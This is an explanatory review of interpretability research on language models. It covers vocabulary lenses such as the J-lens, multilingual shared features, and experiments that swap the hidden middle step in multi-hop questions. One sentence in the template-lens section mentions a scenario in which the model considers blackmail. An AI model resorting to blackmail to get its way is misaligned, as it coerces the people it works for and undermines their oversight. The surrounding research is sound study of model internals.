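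One of Anthropic's examples is a two-step question with "Mars" as the unspoken middle step and "red" as the answer. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58% of the model. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through and never ranked "Mars" first.

Anthropic's researchers also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts: multi-step recall, word association, translation, arithmetic, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. For each prompt, they chose in advance the word the model should use as an intermediate step, then checked how high each lens ranked that word at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for recall and association, and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and found almost none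 of the intermediate words in the association and poetry prompts. The researchers applied the lenses at a full stop in the association prompts and at a line break in the poetry prompts, where the next token reveals little about the intermediate word.

When the researchers scored the lenses on predicting the next token, the ranking was almost reversed. The tuned lens was best at every layer, and the J-lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the model. They count this in the J-lens's favour. The result also bears on the suggestion in *interpreting GPT* that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space". If middle layers held only a rough guess at the next token, the lens that best predicts that token should also best show what the layers contain.

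The tuned lens is hard to trust in the earliest layers for another reason. Anthropic's researchers found that its matrix A_ℓ was close to the identity there, and that the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely by the constant b_ℓ. This constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the vector being read.

For the six-set comparison, the researchers chose intermediates with single-token names, which are the ones the J-lens can show. The test supports the claim that the J-lens is the best of the three at finding such words, but it doesn't measure how many other intermediates all three miss.

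### What the J-lens shows in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most of Anthropic's results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers examined 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.

In one example, the prompt was "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model wrote the numbers from one to five. In the middle layers, the J-lens also showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, these words were replaced by the token the model was about to write.

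"Halfway" and "done" are better examples of nameable intermediates than "thoughts" and "consciousness", because they describe the model's progress through the task and appear in neither the prompt nor the output. "Thoughts" and "consciousness" are close in meaning to "introspect", which is in the prompt, so an input description might cover them.

The same pattern holds across many prompts. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they often contain abstract words related to the task. After that, they mostly show the next token. *Verbalizable Representations* supports these boundaries with several measurements, including how sharply the scores concentrate on a few tokens and how long the same word stays at the top as the model moves through the text. Both are low in the early layers, rise around layer 38,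 and fall near the final layer.

The early layers may look empty because of a limitation of the lens. All of these measurements use the J-lens, which relies on an average Jacobian, and this approximation is cruder when more layers separate the vector from the output. To check whether anything else changes at layer 38, the researchers ran a test that doesn't depend on the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as they changed the proportions. From around layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold.

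This suggests that the boundary is real, at least for country names, but earlier layers may still represent words in a form the J-lens can't read. The boundary at layer 92 is also somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers chose it after looking at the measurements and have no independent definition of where intermediate content ends and output begins.

### How much of the model is in the J-space?

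There are more tokens in the vocabulary than dimensions in the residual stream. As a result, almost any vector can be written as some combination of J-lens vectors if the combination is long enough. Anthropic's researchers therefore limit the number of vectors and require positive weights. The *J-space* at a layer is the set of vectors of the form

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

where each v is the J-lens vector of some token and k is usually no more than 25. For any activation, an algorithm searches for the combination that comes closest. The closest point is the activation's J-space component, and whatever remains lies outside the J-space.

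The researchers got the limit of 25 by adding J-lens vectors one at a time and stopping when the next one improved the fit by less than a random direction would. The typical stopping point was about 25 vectors between layers 38 and 92, and close to zero in the first third of the model.

A group of J-lens vectors can evidently represent one broad concept, such as "animals", so 25 words in the readout don't mean that the model holds 25 separate ideas at once. After the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the readout included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When the researchers gave it lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the top 25 across these layers combined, and only one or two at any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole category appeared by the time the model had read the first few items,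 including words it hadn't read yet.

At the typical number of active vectors, the J-space explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. Anthropic's researchers applied the J-lens to the writing vectors of dictionary features and checked whether the scores concentrated on a few tokens. At the layer with the highest share, about 15% of the features passed this test, after excluding those that simply promote the next token.

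One feature that passed activates on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", and its top tokens are forms of the word "limit" in several languages, even though the model isn't about to write "limit" in these passages. Features outside the J-space include one for the loop variable in a countdown loop and another for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

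Both sides of the argument about the endpoint view can cite these results. A defender of the view can point out that most features lie outside the J-space, and that the examples outside it have straightforward input descriptions. A defender can also argue that J-lens vectors are themselves output descriptions, since each is defined as a direction that makes a certain word more likely. They differ from the usual output descriptions only in that the word may come many tokens later.

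Small shares may still matter a great deal. In a dictionary of a million features, 15% would be 150,000. Variance is also a poor guide to influence. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category and then name it. They split each of various concept vectors into a J-space component, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they used the J-space components to swap one item for another, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainders at equal strength.

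The J-lens has an advantage in that experiment because it is designed to find directions that affect the model's output. But the J-space also seems to matter for reasoning. When the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely output words, so they weren't simply deleting the answer.

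On balance, the J-space is stronger evidence against the view that token descriptions are a good first account of a model than against the view that they cover most units. The defender's point about the other 85% of features is also weaker than it looks, because *Verbalizable Representations* describes the features that align least with the J-space as mostly syntax and bookkeeping, and gives examples, but doesn't count how many have an accurate input description.

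### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They used only 25 prompts of 128 tokens and left out the first four tokens of each because those positions had unusually large vectors. In an informal test on two much smaller models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million), the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at almost every layer. The table compares these tests with Anthropic's.

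| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.6 27B | GPT-2 Small and Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts averaged | 1,000 | 25 | 30, then 150 |
| Layer bands | Three | Four or five, less distinct | Not reported |
| Finding unspoken intermediate words | J-lens best on all six prompt sets | Success on translation and misspellings, arguable success on association, unclear on recall, failure on poetry and arithmetic | Not reported |
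| Predicting the next token | J-lens worse than logit lens through most layers | Not reported | J-lens worse at all 11 layers tested in Small and 22 of 23 in Medium |

The reviewer says the core claims replicated on Qwen. That seems fair for the claim that readable intermediates exist, but generous for the details. Swapping J-lens vectors had only a weak effect on what the model reported. On recall questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. The reviewer thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic could come from experimental mistakes or from Qwen being a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them.

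The GPT-2 result mainly measured next-token prediction, where the J-lens also did badly in Anthropic's own tests, so it is less of a contradiction than it looks. GPT-2 is also one of the models on which the logit lens works best. A more serious problem for the J-lens is that it also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens one to five places further ahead, which is close to what its inventors designed it to capture. The gap was about 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 Small and 5 to 7 in GPT-2 Medium. (A gap of 5 nats means that the J-lens gave the correct token about 150 times less probability.) The smaller gap in the larger model is consistent with the J-lens improving with scale, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

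Sample size probably isn't the main reason for the GPT-2 failure. On GPT-2 Small, increasing the number of prompts from 30 to 150 barely changed the results. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens beat both other lenses with as few as 10 prompts. So few prompts may be enough because a single prompt of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of positions to average over.

The choice of positions made a bigger difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the correct token's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, although the logit lens still performed better at every layer. A few extreme positions can evidently distort the average.

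Model size is a more likely explanation. A small model may do few multi-step computations in a single pass, leaving fewer intermediate words to find. To check this, one could run Anthropic's test for known intermediates on GPT-2, using questions that GPT-2 can answer.

The compute required is unlikely to prevent further replications. Computing the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream, so using 10 prompts instead of 1,000 reduces the compute by a factor of 100. The reviewer's team built a lens from four prompts for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. The lens seemed to do reasonably well, though they didn't check it carefully.

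### Can a vocabulary readout find anything except words?

Words at the top of a lens's list are evidence only if they are relevant and disappear when they should. Like the rankings for single neurons, the list is not evidence by itself.

The J-lens passes some tests of this kind. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top token across a range of layers was "orange". Without this instruction, words like this almost never reached the top. But just mentioning the topic in the prompt had nearly the same effect, so a defender of the endpoint view could describe "orange" as a delayed response to the words "citrus fruits".

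Some words may also rank highly for reasons unrelated to the vector. In the GPT-2 test, both lenses add a fixed amount to each token's score. This amount differs by token, and it had a correlation of 0.66 with the log of the token's frequency. The reviewer raises a similar concern about Anthropic's finding that English words appear in the middle layers during Chinese tasks. English tokens might have larger output vectors, which would put them at the top of the list more often.

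Because the J-lens covers only single tokens, it showed just the fragment "black" in a scenario where the model considers blackmail. Anthropic's researchers built a *template lens* to address this. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word would appear, and averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. The vector for word w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

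where μ_w is the average for that word, μ is the average over all the words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The subtraction removes what all the passages have in common, and the inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot anyway.

The template lens showed "blackmail" as a whole word. On 126 multi-step questions, it found intermediate concepts with names of one to four tokens about equally well, while the J-lens did much worse on longer names. So a larger vocabulary recovers some of what the J-lens misses. But like the tuned lens, the template lens relies on correlations and sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.

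A J-lens readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates these concepts. The J-lens can also miss a concept that has a single-token name, as the researchers showed with verb tense. They compared activations on past-tense and present-tense sentences to find a direction that distinguishes them, then removed the part of it that lay in the J-space. Real past-tense sentences moved the activations about six standard deviations along this direction, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. When the researchers asked the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, "past" rose in the ranking, but the activations barely moved along the tense direction.

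The model can therefore represent a property of the text even when the word for it doesn't appear in the J-lens readout. In a related test, Sonnet 4.5 continued a past-tense passage correctly although "past" was absent from the readout. The word appeared only when the researchers asked when the events took place.

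## Comparing languages: concepts that stay the same when the words change

A vocabulary readout always returns words, so it can't easily show whether a model represents a word or the meaning behind it. A better test is to give the model the same sentence in several languages and check which features are active each time. English, French and Chinese versions of a sentence may share no tokens, so a feature that is active on all three probably responds to the meaning. Researchers also need to test unrelated sentences for comparison, because some features are active on almost any text.

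### Why a list of translations is a poor description

Suppose a feature is active on "small", "petit" and 小. None of these tokens adequately describes the feature's input, because each would wrongly predict that the feature is inactive on the other two. A list of all three could be extended indefinitely with "pequeño", "klein" and so on, and it wouldn't predict whether the feature responds to a word in a language that nobody has checked. A list of tokens is also a poor description when a word spans several tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, processes the French word "contraire" ("opposite") as several tokens, and has to combine them before it activates the features that French shares with other languages.

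"Refers to small size, in any language" describes a feature shared across languages much better than a list of tokens does. This description is compatible with the endpoint view because it describes the feature by context, so shared features are a problem mainly for people who label units with lists of tokens. But the description is in English, and researchers disagree about whether English is just a convenient language for the label or is built into the feature itself.

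### The antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness are active when Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. These features activate a concept of largeness, which the model then expresses in the language of the question.

Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to split the computation into an operation (find the antonym), an operand (small) and a language. They labeled 27 features as multilingual, and 20 of these were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 had enough influence to appear in the simplified graph for every prompt, so the three computations overlap less than the sets of active features do.

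The researchers then changed each part separately:

- **Operation:** They suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question.
- **Operand:** They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, which they took from an English prompt containing "hot". The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
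- **Language:** They replaced the early features that detect the language of the prompt. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

The first two results are good evidence that the features are shared, because features from an English prompt had the intended effect in French and Chinese. They also show why the antonym features have no fixed output description: they help produce a word for "large" when the operand is "small", and a word for "cold" when the operand is "hot".

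The evidence for how the circuit works is weaker. To change the model's answer from an antonym to a synonym, the researchers had to raise the synonym features to six times their normal activation, although the answer began to change at about four times in every language. The antonym features also seem to act partly by changing which positions attention heads attend to, an effect that attribution graphs don't explain.

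### Larger models share more features

To find out whether this sharing extends beyond one question, the researchers collected paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of languages and each layer, they calculated

overlap = (number of features active on both versions) / (number active on either version)

For example, if 30 features are active on the English paragraph, 30 on the French one and 20 on both, the two paragraphs share 20 of the 40 distinct features, an overlap of 50%. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

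Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese. Neither pair shares an alphabet, so similar spelling can't explain the increase. Still, comparing two models can't separate the effect of size from other differences, such as training data.

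### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea beyond human languages. It proposes that a model maps text, arithmetic, code, images and sound into one shared space in its middle layers, and that words from its main training language can partly describe this space. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from vision, hearing and other senses.

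Their first test is whether two inputs with the same meaning have more similar vectors than two unrelated inputs:

sim(h(sentence), h(translation)) > sim(h(sentence), h(unrelated sentence))

Wu and colleagues took 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences and compared the residual stream vectors at each sentence's last token. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The vectors for translations were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

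The second test uses the logit lens to check whether a middle layer gives more probability to the next word in the input language or to its equivalent in the main training language. On 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia, Llama-3 gave the English translation of the next word more probability than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31 of its 32 layers.

In the third test, steering, Wu and colleagues derived directions from English words, used them to change the middle layers while the model processed another type of input, and checked whether the output changed as expected.

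| Input | Evidence of a shared representation | Effect of steering with English words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Chinese text | Similar vectors for translations (Chinese only) | "Good" and "Bad" changed the sentiment of the continuation about as well as their translations did |
| Arithmetic | "5+3" closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with other values | "4=1+3" became "4=1+2+1", with over 90% success on such sums at the best strength |
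| Python code | "and" likely at commas in lists, and argument names likely before arguments | Up to 67% of calls to range(end) became range(0, end) |
| Images | Similar vectors for images and their captions | The model reported a different color |
| Audio | Similar vectors for sounds and their labels | Predictions shifted between mammals and other sources of sound |

Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. "5+3" and "five plus three" may look similar only because "5" and "five" have similar input vectors, so the comparison with "two plus six" is more informative. In Python lists, "and" might appear because English lists often have "and" after a comma, although it scored higher than "or" and "not". When Wu and colleagues showed a vision-language model images of a single color, the token closest to an image patch was the right color word at most slightly over 20% of the time. That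 is far above chance for a whole vocabulary, but most patches didn't have a readable color name.

The steering results show that the shared directions affect the output. In the color experiment, each image contained two colors and the researchers changed only one, to check that they weren't just making the model more likely to say a particular word. The arithmetic result is weaker evidence than it seems. Wu and colleagues take the extra "+1" as a sign that they changed the model's reasoning, but the intervention may have changed only the "2", and the model could then have added "+1" to complete "4=1+2".

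### Are the shared concepts English words?

In an influential early study, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues tested Llama-2, which Meta trained mostly on English. The tasks were simple, such as repeating or translating a word, and the expected answers contained no English. The researchers used the logit lens to read token probabilities from the model's layers, then added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the right word in each language. In the middle layers, the English word was more probable than the word in the output language.

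*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), by Dumas and colleagues, used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. According to the summary in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026), by Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, these interventions partly separated the concept from the language of the output. This result is compatible with both sides of the dispute, because even if the concept were an English word, the model could translate it into the new output language at the end.

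Other models give better evidence that shared concepts needn't be English. Wu and colleagues found that Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, favored Chinese in its middle layers even when the input was English. BLOOM, whose training languages are more balanced, didn't clearly favor any language. The tokens closest to its middle-layer vectors were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning, yet translations still had similar vectors. A model can therefore share representations between languages even when the logit lens doesn't map them to meaningful words.

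Anthropic's researchers think the features in the middle of Claude 3.5 Haiku are multilingual but that English is the default output. The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages. Those words depend more on extra features that promote a concept in a particular language.

### Swapping "big" for "long"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment in which the model seems to favor English internally. When asked in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), the model answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long").

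The outside reviewer of that paper worries that this result could be spurious. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests that the vectors for an English word and its translation may be quite similar, differing mainly by a component for the language. As a simplified version of this, suppose that

v(big) = B + E and v(大) = B + C

v(long) = L + E and v(长) = L + C

where B and L are the meanings, E is English and C is Chinese. Swapping "big" for "long" moves the activation in the direction

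v(long) − v(big) = L − B

The English component cancels out. Swapping 大 for 长 would move the activation in exactly the same direction, so we can't tell from the experiment which language the model was using. The result does suggest that the Chinese answer depends on something English and Chinese words have in common.

The reviewer's other concern, that English tokens may have longer output vectors, could explain why "big" appears in the readout at all. For example, if an activation points exactly along the vector for 大, and the vector for "big" has a cosine of 0.8 with it but is 1.3 times as long, the relative scores are 1 for 大 and 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 for "big". The English word then ranks first even though the model represented only the Chinese one. The same explanation might work for Baichuan-2 if its Chinese tokens have the longer vectors.

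The reviewer didn't test either possibility, and still thinks the paper's results suggest that the model uses English by default. One could test the second possibility by giving every token's vector the same length before ranking the tokens. Neither possibility affects the measured overlap between Claude 3.5 Haiku's features on translated paragraphs, because that measurement doesn't use output vectors.

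### Different probes find different languages

Bayazit and colleagues checked whether the results depend on the measurement method. Across up to 12 models and 27 languages, they compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with a method that doesn't use the vocabulary. That method fits a statistical cluster to each language's activations at each layer, then calculates which cluster a new activation most likely belongs to.

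On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave much more weight to English than did the tuned lens and the clusters, which favored the language of the question. The methods differed most on moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In two models with public training checkpoints, the cluster method and a lens-based method rarely identified the same main language at any stage of training.

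The logit lens alone is therefore weak evidence for an English pivot, but the other methods may also be wrong. The tuned lens may show the output language too early, just as it can show the answer to a two-step question in place of the middle step. The clusters come from activations on text in each language, so they may detect the language the model is reading even if the concepts are in another form. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which method best reflects the model's computation, because nobody independently knows the right answer.

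In translation tasks where English was neither the source nor the target language, Llama-2 often kept a high probability on the English word. Aya-23, a more multilingual model, did so less, and Apertus, which is more multilingual still, did so even less. Whether a language model "thinks in English" may therefore depend on the model.

### When does the model choose a language?

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used patching to separate the choice of language from the content. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to Chinese. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the residual stream vector at the last token of the successful prompt into the same position in the failing prompt.

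A copied vector could carry the meaning of the sentence, or just an instruction such as "write in English". To tell which, Qian and Scherrer also copied vectors from successful translations of unrelated sentences. If these vectors work equally well, the effect can't come from the sentence's meaning.

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the two kinds of information became available at different depths:

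- **English output, layer 16:** When the successful prompt asked for English, patching began to switch the failing output into English at around this layer. Patching at layer 15 improved the match with the English reference translation by about 8 points on average, and patching at layer 16 improved it by 28.5. Vectors from the right sentence and from unrelated sentences had the same effect.
- **Content, layer 17:** When both prompts asked for the same language, a vector from the right sentence improved the translation by 1.8 points, while one from an unrelated sentence made it 2.4 points worse. On a multiple-choice reading test, patching from the right passage raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Vectors from unrelated passages left it near the chance level of 25%.
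- **Other output languages, mostly layers 22–24:** Patching switched the output between more distant languages in up to 44% of cases, but rarely between close relatives such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish.

The order was the same in a Qwen model and a Llama model, although the change was more gradual in Llama. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models set English as a default before the content becomes available.

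The evidence for an early English signal is good, but the patching results don't show that English is the default. The vectors that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English, so the results show that this request takes effect early, not that English is present when the prompt asks for Swedish. Qian and Scherrer also found support for their order of layers using the logit lens, but that method has the problems described above. A model could also have a signal to write in English without representing meanings as English words.

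When they tried to reproduce the switch to English with three to seven hand-checked dictionary features for language per layer, only 0–5% of outputs were in English, compared with 76–97% for most whole-vector patches. The sparse autoencoder rebuilt the activations well, so poor reconstruction probably isn't the main explanation. Even the 50 most relevant features captured only about half of the direction that separates English from the other output language at layers 15 and 16. A survey of dictionary features could therefore miss this signal, even though it has a large effect and is easy to describe in words.

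### Features for particular languages

A model has to put shared concepts into the words of a particular language, and some features seem to specialize in this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in Llama 3.2 1B, using text in 15 languages. They counted a feature as specific to one language if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in that language, and less than half as often in every other language.

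They found 540 such features among about two million, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. This partly agrees with findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the middle layers are the most multilingual, but Anthropic also found highly language-specific features in the earliest layers. The 10% requirement may explain the difference, since it excludes features that respond to individual words. It also means that the count of 540 leaves out some language-specific features.

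Suppressing the features for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on others, and strengthening them could shift the output into that language. Andrylie and colleagues changed many features across several layers and at every token, while Qian and Scherrer changed a few features in one layer at one token. A model's choice of language may be spread too widely for the smaller intervention to work. Even directly swapping the concepts "Spanish" and "French" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't change the language in which it continued a Spanish passage.

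Automatically written labels for these features can describe what is in a passage but omit its language, even though "active on English text" is a simple description of the input. Andrylie and colleagues had a language model write the labels, and another model used them to predict the features' activity on new text with a median accuracy of about 75%. The labels for two English features in the last layer mention conversational fragments, filler words, dates and punctuation, but not English.

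## Changing the unspoken middle step in multi-hop recall

A lens or a feature label can show that "Texas" is active inside a model while the model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, but not that the model uses "Texas" to get the answer. The model might have memorised that questions about Dallas and capitals end in "Austin", with "Texas" active only as an association. To test this, researchers change the middle step inside the model without changing the prompt. If the model reaches "Austin" by way of Texas, replacing Texas with California at that step should make it answer "Sacramento".

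This test is demanding because it requires a particular wrong answer. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin", but random damage would very rarely make it output "Sacramento".

### Early evidence for a middle step

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) examined questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer, a model has to identify the performer as John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. The paper found that models identify the bridge entity in early layers and only then look up the answer, in later layers.

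This order may explain why a model sometimes stores both facts but can't combine them. Each layer has its own weights, so if the model identifies John Lennon too late, it can't use a fact stored only in the earlier layers. The researchers tested this idea with *back-patching*, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and runs the model onwards from there. The earlier layers then run again with the bridge entity already identified. Back-patching fixed up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly. This is a best-case figure, because it counts a question as fixed if any one of the back-patches produced the right answer.

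Li and colleagues edited the bridge entity directly. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they used the logit lens to find bridge entities in the middle layers, then redirected the model's answer by patching along the directions they found.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the Dallas question as their introductory example of two-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to the summary of the graph in *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model first determined that Dallas is in Texas, then predicted "Austin" from two ideas, "Texas" and "say a capital". Lindsey and colleagues report that they could also manipulate the Texas step.

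### Texas neurons in Llama

Lindsey and colleagues used dictionary features, which might have separated steps that the model mixes together. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions about state capitals. For each question, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the model's five highest logits and kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total.

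This left 257 neurons on the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with a different type of unit.

To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, which has only two neurons, the model named the capital of another state. Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state", and each change fitted the group's supposed role.

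Arora and colleagues could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions by rescaling the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group. On the Dallas question, that would mean answering "Texas", the word the model normally leaves unspoken. The neuron's automatically written description is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. This may be right about where the neuron is active, but it doesn't show that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital.

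This is good evidence that individual neurons can matter for a step in the reasoning, but weaker evidence about the whole computation, because Arora and colleagues selected the 23 neurons by hand and chose the multiplier separately for each group. Also, when researchers suppress "Texas", they can predict only that the model will name some other capital. To predict which one, they have to substitute a specific state for Texas.

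### How to swap two concepts

Anthropic's researchers change the middle step using J-lens vectors, which give each vocabulary token a direction at each layer. These directions overlap, so removing one and adding another can have side effects. Their method instead calculates how much of each of the two concepts the activation contains, then swaps the amounts.

Let v_s be the J-lens vector of the source concept (such as "spider"), v_t the vector of the target concept (such as "ant"), and h the residual stream vector. The researchers put the two J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V = [v_s v_t] and calculate

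c = V†h

where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. The two entries of c, called *coordinates*, are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together come closest to h. The new activation is

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two coordinates.

Here is an example in three dimensions:

v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0), h = (2.3, 0.4, 1)

The first two entries of h are exactly 2 v_s + 0.5 v_t, since 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.3 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The coordinates are therefore (2, 0.5). Exchanging them gives 0.5 v_s + 2 v_t = (1.7, 1.6, 0). The third entry of h lies outside the plane of the two vectors, so it stays at 1, and the result is

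h_new = (1.7, 1.6, 1)

The pseudoinverse matters because v_s and v_t overlap. The dot product of h with v_s is 2.3 and with v_t is 1.7, but most of the 1.7 comes from the part of h that points along v_s. Dot products alone would therefore make the target look almost as strong as the source.

Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler version:

h_new = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

A swap does nothing if the activation contains equal amounts of both concepts, and very little if it contains hardly any of either. It can also fail if the model uses the middle step but represents it in a direction other than the J-lens vector.

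### From spider to ant

The researchers tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. They swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant" at every token position, and the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". They inserted only the direction for "ant", and the model produced the number of legs itself.

The output description "makes the model more likely to output 'ant'" is true of this direction on average. On this prompt, though, the direction makes the model output "6", which a reader can't predict from the description without also knowing how the rest of the model uses the concept.

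In a larger test, the researchers used 50 two-step questions with known bridge entities and replaced each bridge with a random alternative from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top prediction became the answer that fitted the new bridge. Swaps succeeded on 54% of the questions in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points, so the lower figure for Haiku, the smallest of the three models, could be partly due to chance.

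Swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions succeeded substantially less often than J-lens swaps in all three models. Deleting the bridge entity's J-lens direction, instead of swapping it, disturbed the model's output about twice as much as deleting its logit lens or tuned lens direction. The tuned lens's weaker results fit its tendency to show the answer instead of the middle step.

Swaps can also fail because J-lens vectors cover only single tokens. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model answered "Russian". Intervening on the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the opening fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven", didn't change this answer. With the template lens, which has a vector for each whole name, swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven.

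The researchers then compared the two lenses on 112 swaps, 59 of which involved multi-token names. The J-lens did much worse on these names than on single-token ones, while the template lens did about equally well on both. But the 50 questions in the main test all had single-token bridges, so name length can't explain the 30% of swaps that failed in Sonnet and Opus. The model may represent some of those bridges in a direction that doesn't match the token's vector, or it may not need the bridge.

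Swapping representations can also change a model's decision. The researchers showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging these representations reversed the model's choice in both versions. The prompt names both strategies, so "repeat" and "switch" aren't nameable intermediates in the strict sense. But it doesn't state which one the model should choose, and the J-lens showed mainly the appropriate one. The outside reviewer found this example particularly convincing and could not think of a good alternative explanation (*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*).

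### Which part of the representation matters?

Since the J-lens picks out only directions that affect the output, these swaps can't show whether the model also represents the bridge entity in some other way that matters just as much. To check, Anthropic's researchers built a representation of each bridge entity without using the J-lens.

For China, for example, the researchers collected prompts that imply the country through different clues and ask different questions about it. They averaged the model's activations over these prompts and subtracted the average over all the bridge entities. The result is a *probe*, a direction that distinguishes prompts about China from the rest. They split the probe into a part inside the J-space, made from up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance.

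The researchers repeated the swaps with each part on 90 two-step questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Original J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

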